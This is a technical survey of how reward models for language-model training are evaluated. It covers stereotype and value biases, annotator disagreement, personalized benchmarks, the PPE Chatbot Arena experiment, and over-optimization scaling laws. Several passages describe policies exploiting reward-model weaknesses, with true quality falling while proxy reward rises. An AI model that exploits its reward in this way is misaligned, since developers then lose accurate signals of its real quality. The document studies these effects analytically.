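Besides favouring answers for their length, jargon or formatting, a reward model can favour answers that rest on a stereotype or on one set of values. The benchmarks described so far hardly test for stereotypes or values. Ghazaryan and Dönmez, at the University of Stuttgart, therefore turned five existing tests of safety, moral judgment and social bias into preference pairs. They tested 27 models on these pairs and studied five closely: ArmoRM, Eurus-RM-7B, the 8B Skywork-Reward trained on the cleaned data, InternLM2-7B-Reward and INF-ORM-70B. INF-ORM-70B is a Llama 3.1 model whose developers took Skywork's pairs and had GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen answer was than the rejected one.

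### Moral judgment and stereotypes

Three of the tests have right answers. Gretel pairs a safe response with an unsafe one. Moral Stories gives a situation and two courses of action, such as a man who can't find his toothbrush and either buys a new one or uses his partner's. ETHICS covers five kinds of moral judgment, including whether an excuse is reasonable. The table shows accuracy in percent:

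| Model | RewardBench | Gretel | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 70.3 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 92.8 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 90.5 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 73.8 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 75.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 84.0 | 95.1 | 72.1 |

INF-ORM-70B has the highest RewardBench score but doesn't lead on any of the three tests. Eurus-RM-7B has the lowest score and does best on Moral Stories.

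The ETHICS scores depend heavily on the prompt. At first, the researchers asked whether an action was morally acceptable and had the reward models score a description of an action as if it were the reply. On closely matched pairs of everyday actions, INF-ORM-70B got 39.4 percent right. When the researchers instead asked for a description of an acceptable action, it got 99.6 percent right.

StereoSet tests for bias more directly. Each item has a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and three continuations. One fits a stereotype ("He came here illegally"), one contradicts it ("He is a legal citizen") and one is irrelevant. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report log-odds, shown in this table after conversion to the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the anti-stereotypical sentence above the stereotypical one. A model with no leaning either way would score 50%.

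| Model | Overall | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 47 | 37 | 39 | 56 | 56 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 49 | 36 | 42 | 57 | 60 |
| ArmoRM | 46 | 33 | 39 | 54 | 54 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 59 | 48 | 52 | 67 | 67 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45 | 36 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Opposite leanings cancel out in four of the five models, so they look almost neutral overall. Skywork-Reward mostly avoided racial and religious stereotypes and mostly chose gender and occupational ones. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider pool, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none leaned significantly the other way on either. The figures for religion are less certain because they rest on only 78 pairs.

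A model can also avoid stereotypes by ignoring the context. When the choice was between a stereotypical sentence and an irrelevant one, four of the models chose the stereotypical sentence in 87 to 95 percent of pairs, which is reasonable because only that sentence relates to the prompt. InternLM2-7B-Reward, the best at avoiding stereotypes, chose the irrelevant sentence 56 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, that figure fell to 13 percent. Its share of anti-stereotypical choices also fell, from 59 to 45 percent, so it no longer stood out from the other models.

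WinoGender uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that he/she could pay with cash." Skywork-Reward scored the male version higher in 73 percent of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65 percent. INF-ORM-70B had no clear preference, although it shares a base-model family and most of its training pairs with Skywork-Reward. ArmoRM was the closest to neutral on WinoGender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, so an audit using only WinoGender would have missed its bias.

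Small differences on WinoGender mean little. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same inputs with a different batch size, which should affect only rounding, between 2 and 20 percent of the choices changed. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence also reduced Skywork-Reward's preference for the male version from 73 to 61 percent.

### Social bias and benchmark rank

To find out whether RewardBench predicts any of this, the researchers used the 24 models with published scores. Eleven of them are DPO-trained policies, tested through their implicit rewards, so the researchers also repeated the analysis on the other 13. The table gives rank correlations with RewardBench scores:

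| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on Gretel, Moral Stories and ETHICS | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Size of gender bias on WinoGender | −0.09 | −0.27 |

The correlations for racial and religious stereotypes are statistically significant in both groups, and those for gender aren't significant in either. The correlation of 0.80 for moral and safety judgments is significant, but much of it comes from the difference between dedicated reward models and DPO-trained policies. Among the dedicated models alone, it falls to 0.48 (p = 0.10).

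The correlations for race and religion disappeared (−0.06 and −0.01) when the researchers compared models only with others from the same base-model family. Some families rank high and also avoid these stereotypes, so a model's family predicts stereotype avoidance better than its RewardBench score does. Even these correlations, then, don't show that a developer can reduce bias by choosing a higher-ranked model.

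Ghazaryan and Dönmez treated the non-stereotypical sentence as the better one but didn't ask people which they would choose. They also didn't train policies with the reward models, so it isn't clear how much of the bias would reach a finished chatbot.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Prepared pairs reveal only the biases that researchers think to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-token answer to a question, then sorted the tokens by score. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 answers, and each model built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000. The tokens included word fragments, emoji and pieces of code as well as whole words.

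The researchers tested ten models from the RewardBench leaderboard, including ArmoRM and three from Skywork. Two of the others came from a single developer, who trained them on the same preference data but started from different base models:

| | Built on Gemma 2 2B | Built on Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | LOVE (4.56), felicity, wonder, HOPE | freedom (3.36), LOVE, LIFE, opportunity |
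| Among the lowest scores | Words for violent crimes, "Hitler", slurs | Fragments of code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.31, the second lowest in its vocabulary. The Gemma-based model put "blacks" near the bottom. The name of a group of people is an odd answer to this question, which could explain a low score but not why "homosexuals" scored below nearly every meaningless fragment of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in safety data, so the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves. They didn't test this by changing the training data.

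The ten models' rankings were all positively correlated, though some pairs agreed much more closely than others. Models tended to rank tokens similarly if they had the same base model or developer, were similar in size, or were close together on the RewardBench leaderboard. When the researchers entered all four factors into one regression, leaderboard position accounted for most of the effect. The effect of the base model fell just short of significance at the 5 percent level, although a stepwise version of the analysis kept it as a factor.

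The reward models also tended to score common English words higher than rare ones, which again suggests that the base models influenced the scores. For the "greatest thing" prompt, this remained true in five of the ten models after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. There is no obvious reason for a reward model to score common words higher, but base models learn to predict them during pretraining.

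### Values inherited from the base model

The same group, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), tested the role of the base model directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

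When the prompt was for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (about 0.4 standard deviations). Both families still gave communion words high scores. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

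The researchers then checked the language models that developers use to build these reward models. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so it existed before either company tuned its model.

To see how this difference compared with others between the two models, they borrowed DPO's implicit reward, treating one model as the starting model and the other as the trained one. For a token with probability p under the first and q under the second, this gives log q − log p. This raw difference can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

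score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.30. The score is the average probability times the log difference, or 0.175 × 1.79 = 0.31. A junk token with probabilities of one in ten billion and one in a million has a larger log difference, 9.2, but a score of about 0.000005.

Of the roughly 85,500 tokens that both models share, "Freedom" had the highest score, meaning it most distinguished Llama. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers compared seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations. The gap generally grew with model size.

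These comparisons can't show how much of the difference would remain if both reward models had the same training. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. On Skywork's 77,000 cleaned pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a different dataset, they needed at least about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap.

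More training data doesn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 pairs. In the earlier study, the single developer's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so full training might change the base model's values more. They also used small models and didn't test training sets with millions of pairs, such as the 26 million used for Skywork-Reward-V2.

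### How often annotators split

No single answer to the "greatest thing" question is correct, so a reward model that favours freedom over love hasn't made a mistake. A reward model can be at fault by departing from what people prefer, as the models in the previous section did when they rewarded jargon that most people disliked, and better labels can correct this. It can also be at fault by imposing one answer where people differ, and no single label can represent a divided group. A reward model that sides with the majority on every pair would score 100 percent against majority labels and still go against a large minority on many pairs.

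In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often annotators disagreed. They obtained each annotator's labels for two datasets, because the public versions gave only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five each. HelpSteer2's public release also left out the items with the most disagreement.

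The researchers counted a pair as split if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless none of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, annotators split on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators on both sides had strong preferences on 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and labelled the causes. A pair could have several:

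| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer described the server and the other displayed its command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request. In most of these cases, the minority vote reflects a real preference rather than a mistake, so the agreement ceiling described earlier comes partly from differences in taste. Errors also played a part in up to a quarter of the cases, and there one side may have been wrong. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the researchers agreed with one another only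 moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Length was the most common cause in both datasets, which is another reason not to penalize it equally on every prompt.

### Confident scores on divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are evenly divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models they trained from Llama 3 8B. One of these predicted HelpSteer2's ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they split, and 1.34 when they split with strong preferences on both sides. The gap was therefore nearly as large for the most divided pairs as for the unanimous ones.

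Developers usually combine the annotators' votes into one label, so a three-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. When the researchers kept every vote as a separate training example, the models still didn't distinguish well between pairs that annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on. Skywork's 27B model was also overconfident. On MultiPref, its scores implied an average probability of 0.84 for its preferred answer when the annotators agreed, and 0.76 when most of them had called the pair a tie.

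### A correct answer for one person

One way to avoid labels on which people disagree is to ask what a particular person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Davis, does this with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset. For each question, the dataset also has the user's earlier posts and a rubric listing what that user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that followed the rubric and a rejected answer that avoided the rubric's points.

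In one item, a doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends talking openly and proposing a change of direction, while the rejected answer discusses how to make the research more interesting. Both give sensible advice, but only the chosen answer addresses the question about the supervisor, and many other people would probably prefer it too.

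Human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal rubric, chosen answers averaged at least 4.84 and rejected ones at most 1.49. The rejected answers also scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues say that the answers in each pair differ only in how well they suit the user.

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model in all three subjects, perhaps partly because it had written the answers. Its highest accuracy was 75.94 percent, on the lifestyle questions. Among reward models that output a single score, InternLM2-7B-Reward was best, with 66.0 percent on the arts, 71.7 on lifestyle and 75.0 on society. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B model scored between 66.6 and 71.9 percent.

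These figures do not measure how well the models adapt to a person, because the models saw neither the rubric nor the user's earlier posts in the main test. They could only pick the answer that seemed better in general, which was often the one the user wanted. When Gemini 3 Flash saw the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 percent. So the difficult part is working out what a user wants. Giving ordinary reward models the user's earlier posts made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues got better results by training a separate model to predict the rubric from those posts and giving the predicted rubric to the reward model.

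Writing style may also explain some of the above-chance accuracy. A simple classifier trained only on how often each answer used words such as "the" and "of" reached 61 to 65 percent, close to some of the reward models' scores.

Ma and colleagues also claim that accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will work in best-of-N sampling and PPO. They tested six reward models, three from Skywork-Reward-V2 and three from InternLM2, with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters. In best-of-N sampling, each reward model picked from 16 answers, and a larger language model scored the picked answers against the users' rubrics.

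| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate reward model came second in both tests, even though it did slightly worse than chance on the arts questions.

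Ma and colleagues emphasize another measure, NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Their benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, well above the two older personalized test sets they compared it with. But with six models and their formula, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, so the high values show little more than that InternLM2 7B came first each time.

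The PPO runs were also unusual because they had no KL penalty. Two of the six policies ended up with lower average scores than the untrained policy. Ma and colleagues report narrow error bars for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't make up for having only six models in the correlation.

### One score or a range of opinions

One reply is that a single reward model needs an aggregate target. PPO requires one number for each answer, and a chatbot with no information about its users can't tailor its answers to each of them. If 60 percent of people prefer a short answer to a long one, giving everyone the short answer satisfies more people. Developers who want personalized answers can give the model information about the user.

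This argument supports siding with the majority, but it doesn't justify treating a narrow majority like a near-unanimous one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 split implies a score gap of 0.41, while a 95–5 split implies a gap of 2.94. A reward model that gives both pairs a gap near 2.94 loses information that developers could have used.

Even correct score gaps wouldn't preserve a variety of answers in a trained policy. Under the usual penalized objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5, so two equally likely answers would end up at 60 and 40 percent. With β = 0.05, a value that developers use, the same gap multiplies the odds by more than 3,000, and the answer that 40 percent of people prefer almost disappears.

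Zhang and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of ratings for each answer. Suppose four people rate one answer 3, while two rate another answer 1 and two rate it 5. Both answers average 3, so a single score can't distinguish them, but the spread of the ratings can. The researchers trained models on every annotator's ratings and used the predicted distributions to identify pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed. Their models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models at separating these pairs from those on which annotators agreed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DRM, the 2026 model that generates a range of possible ratings, uses the same idea.

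Developers still need a rule for turning the distribution into a decision. If one answer gets ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 3 and another gets 5, 5, 5 and 1, the second has the higher average, but a developer who wants to avoid making anyone very unhappy would choose the first. Predicting the distribution lets developers make that choice deliberately. They could also use the predicted distribution to find prompts where the policy should ask what the user means, although Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges often give a policy a lower score for asking.

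## Preference Proxy Evaluations: nine reward models tested by human votes

Most of the studies described so far examined how a reward model chooses between prepared answers. A few also trained policies, but judged the results with language models or automatic tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct test. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained the same language model separately with nine reward models and had people vote on the resulting policies' answers. They then checked which benchmark scores would have predicted the votes.

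Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts, one based on people's votes and the other on questions with checkable answers. Researchers still use both. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested DRM on them in September 2026.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these votes, spread evenly over 20 popular models. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 comparisons from what was left. They favoured models that had gone through RLHF, so both answers are usually competent, which makes choosing between them harder than in RewardBench's Chat section.

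A reward model's accuracy on this part is the share of votes it matches, leaving out ties. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6 percent. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, matched 67.7 percent, and an ensemble of language-model judges matched 68.6 percent. Each label is a single visitor's vote, so disagreement between people limits these scores, as it did on the older test sets. The researchers don't report how often two visitors agree on the same pair, so it isn't clear how close these scores are to the highest achievable score.

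A rule that always picks the longer answer matched 59.8 percent of the human votes, more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.3 percent) or Skywork's 27B model (56.6 percent), although both models had led RewardBench. Nemotron's scores seem to have depended less on length than the votes did. When the shorter answer won, Nemotron matched 62.7 percent of the votes, more than any other model or judge, while Starling-RM-34B matched 39.2 percent.

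About 45 percent of the prompts are in languages other than English, but language affected accuracy less than M-RewardBench's results would suggest. ArmoRM matched 60.9 percent of votes on English prompts and 60.1 percent on the others, and Athene-RM-70B did slightly better outside English. PPE's prompts come from people writing in a language they chose, whereas M-RewardBench used machine translations. The low ceiling on agreement with human votes may also hide some of the difference between languages.

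### Answers that a program can mark

The second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. Frick and colleagues took the prompts from five existing tests:

| Test | Subject |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge |
| MATH | Competition mathematics |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science |
| MBPP-Plus | Short Python programs |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions |

Four language models wrote the answers, and a program marked each one right or wrong, for example by running its code. All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't find the correct ones by recognizing a stronger model's style. The models also made the mistakes on their own, whereas RM-Bench's chat items contain errors that GPT-4o inserted on request. The researchers mostly dropped prompts where fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the answers were correct, because these are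 of little use for testing how well a reward model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

From these answers they computed ordinary accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Athene-RM-70B scored 69 percent, and most of the other reward models scored between 56 and 64 percent. They also drew best-of-K curves, where K means the same as N in best-of-N sampling. For each K from 1 to 32, they calculated how often the reward model's favourite among K randomly drawn answers was correct:

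score(K) = E[ g(the answer with the highest reward among K) ]

Here g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and E is the average over random draws.

To see why the curve is useful, suppose a language model has written 15 correct and 17 wrong answers to a question. The reward model gives its highest score to one of the wrong answers, perhaps because of that answer's layout, but ranks all 15 correct answers above the other 16 wrong ones.

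| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the picked answer is correct | 47% | 70% | 82% | 75% | 50% | 0% |

With a small K, the draw seldom includes the one overrated answer, so the reward model usually picks a correct one. As K grows, the draw includes the overrated answer more often, and the reward model picks it every time it appears. At K = 32, the reward model always picks it. The curve therefore shows over-optimization that accuracy on pairs would not reveal, since the reward model ranks 240 of the 255 possible pairs correctly, or 94 percent.

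Frick and colleagues recorded the highest point of each curve and its value at K = 32. If a reward model hasn't been over-optimized, the two are equal. The amount of over-optimization depends on which model wrote the answers being scored. On answers by Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward peaked at an average of 56.5 percent across the five tests but fell to 46.2 percent at K = 32. On answers by Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 60.8 to 58.1 percent.

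### From 16 answers to a trained policy

The researchers chose nine popular general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. They then ran the same procedure with each:

1. They collected 8,000 prompts. Of these, 7,000 came from the pool of 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH.
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, or 128,000 in total. The researchers varied the randomness of the sampling to get more diverse answers.
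3. Each reward model scored all the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one. For the rejected answer, the researchers drew a rank at random and took the answer that the reward model had put there. They used the same ranks for all nine reward models.
4. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each of the nine sets of pairs.
5. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena along with three Llama models they hadn't trained, including the starting model. These twelve models competed only against one another, and visitors learned a model's name only after voting.

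Between September 10 and 16, 2024, an estimated 6,120 visitors cast 12,190 votes, or about 190 for each pair of models. All nine reward models had scored the same answers, so any difference between the policies came from chance or from how the reward models ranked those answers.

### Which policies people preferred

Chatbot Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale borrowed from chess ratings:

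P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 38 points corresponds to winning about 55 percent of the time. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on the two parts of PPE:

| Reward model | Matches human votes | Prefers correct answers | Policy's Arena Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
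| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

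Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 1228, so training with Athene-RM-70B closed about three-quarters of the gap in human votes between the 8B starting model and the 70B model.

Four of the nine policies scored 2 to 6 points below the starting model. These gaps are well within the margin of error, so training with these reward models probably had little effect. Meta had already trained the starting model on preferences, which may have left less room for improvement. The top four policies are clearly better than the starting model, and ArmoRM's is borderline.

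A larger reward model didn't guarantee a better policy. The policy trained with InternLM2's 7B reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20B version, and their intervals are far apart. The policy trained with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest. Athene's 70B model led to a better policy than its 8B model, but only by 7 points, and those intervals overlap.

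Voters' taste for long, formatted answers explains only a small part of the gains. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the scores statistically for length and Markdown, Athene-RM-70B's lead over the starting model fell from 38 points to 32, and InternLM2-7B's fell from 26 to 24. Nemotron's policy still scored below the starting model, so brevity alone doesn't explain its poor result.

### Which scores predicted the votes

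Among the measures from the human-vote part of PPE, accuracy best predicted a policy's Arena Score. The researchers report an overall correlation of 0.77. They also used the 16,038 votes to test how well each reward model ranks the 20 chat models in the data. The reward model compares the answers in every pair, and the researchers rank the chat models by how often it favours them. The agreement between this ranking and the one from human votes had almost no correlation with the Arena Scores.

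Skywork's 27B model ranked the 20 chat models closer to the human ranking than any other reward model did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it didn't improve on the starting model. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out over the many comparisons that involve each chat model. DPO, however, trains on individual pairs, and in this experiment every answer came from the same model, so knowing which chat model is better overall didn't help. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post about PPE, LMArena suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing models.

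Accuracy on the questions with checkable answers also predicted the votes, but less well. Mathematics was the most predictive of the five subjects. The researchers point out that correctness and human preference differ. For example, InternLM2's 20B model was better at preferring correct answers, but its 7B model matched slightly more human votes and trained the better policy. Adjusting the Arena Scores for style slightly weakened their correlations with human-vote accuracy but did not change their correlations with correctness.

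The measures of over-optimization weren't especially informative. InternLM2-7B-Reward had one of the steepest falls on its best-of-K curve for Claude's answers, yet the policy trained with it came third. Frick and colleagues suggest that these measures matter less for DPO because the policy trains on a fixed set of answers. With PPO, the policy generates new answers during training and can learn to produce ones that the reward model overrates.

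The researchers also asked whether a reward model's weakest subject matters more than its average. They divided the votes into six overlapping categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and rescaled the scores so that each category had the same mean and spread. They then compared the Arena Scores with each reward model's lowest category score, its highest, and points in between. Scores at the low end predicted the Arena Scores best for nearly every measure, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80. The researchers attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any subject in which the reward model is weak. An increase from 0.77 to 0.80 is too small to support this explanation on its own, but most of the other measures show the same pattern.

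RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the Arena Scores. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, had a lower RewardBench score than either Skywork model, yet its policy gained 26 points and theirs gained nothing. But the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the range of scores was narrow. RewardBench might separate good reward models from bad ones even if it can't rank the good ones. The researchers tested weaker reward models, such as Starling-RM-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, on PPE but didn't train policies with them, so the experiment can't test this.

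### How much nine reward models can show

Nine reward models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.95 (author's calculation), so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* still describes PPE as "a reliable benchmark for real-world reward model evaluation" because of its correlation with RLHF results.

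The accuracies and Arena Scores in the table above also don't quite reproduce the headline figure. Their correlation is 0.71, which lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.08. It depends heavily on the two Athene models, which came first and second on both measures. Without them, it is only 0.28 (author's calculations). Of the remaining seven models, Skywork's 8B model matched the most votes, and OffsetBias matched fewer than the rule of picking the longer answer. Yet the policy trained with OffsetBias scored 24 points higher than the one trained with Skywork's 8B model.

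The company Nexusflow developed the Athene models, and four of the seven team members named in *Athene-Llama3-70B* (Frick, Jin and colleagues, 2024) are also among the PPE paper's nine authors. Zhilin Wang notes in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) that it isn't clear whether Athene-RM-70B was trained on data from the same distribution as PPE. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes would probably predict other Chatbot Arena votes well and train a policy that the site's visitors like. Its success would be real, but it would give less evidence of how well PPE works for a developer with different users.

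Even without such training data, the benchmark and the experiment are very similar. Seven-eighths of the training prompts came from the same pool as PPE's human votes, and visitors to the same website judged the policies. The researchers excluded PPE's questions from the MMLU-Pro and MATH prompts but don't say whether they did the same for the 7,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. RewardBench's prompts had no particular connection to the training prompts. A benchmark that matches a developer's own prompts and users may predict better than one that doesn't, whatever the quality of its items.

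The number of comparisons is another problem. The researchers correlated 74 combinations (5 measures on each of 5 tests and 7 measures on each of 7 categories of votes) with the same nine Arena Scores. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Even if none of the 74 were truly related to the outcome, about four would be expected to pass that threshold by chance (author's calculation). This is less of a concern for overall accuracy, the most obvious measure to try, than for findings such as the importance of the weakest category or the predictive power of mathematics.

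The intervals around the Arena Scores may also be too narrow for comparing reward models. They reflect uncertainty from the votes but not from training, because the researchers trained only one policy with each reward model. Repeating the DPO training with the examples in a different random order could change a policy's score by an unknown amount, and a change of a few points would be enough to reorder the bottom four.

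Zhilin Wang mainly doubts whether developers need the second part of PPE, because if a program can mark an answer, they can use that program as the reward during training. He acknowledges that such programs reject some correct answers, for example "180 minutes" where the expected answer is "3 hours", so a reward model can still be useful alongside them. He also warns that developers could raise their PPE scores by training on marked answers to the same five tests. The human-vote part is easier to protect because Chatbot Arena can supply new votes at any time.

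Frick and colleagues caution that their results apply to one base model and one training method. Later experiments with other setups also give reason for caution. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models with similar accuracy on PPE's human votes and two other benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train a Qwen3 8B policy, one policy's performance collapsed while its reward kept rising. Malik and colleagues found reward models that did well on their benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but did worse than others in PPO.

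In the Berkeley experiment, DPO used only the order in which a reward model ranked 16 answers, so multiplying all the model's scores by 100 would have changed nothing. Two reward models that ranked every answer identically would have produced the same DPO training data, but they could have very different effects in PPO, which uses the scores themselves.

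## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Researchers mostly use simulated preferences to study how a reward model's errors affect training, because asking people to judge a policy at every stage would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this approach at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They called InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

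### True reward rises, then falls

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score for each method of optimization:

best-of-N: R = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The constant α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d depends only on N. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

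| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 0 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gain in true reward | 0 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they ran the experiment up to N = 60,000.

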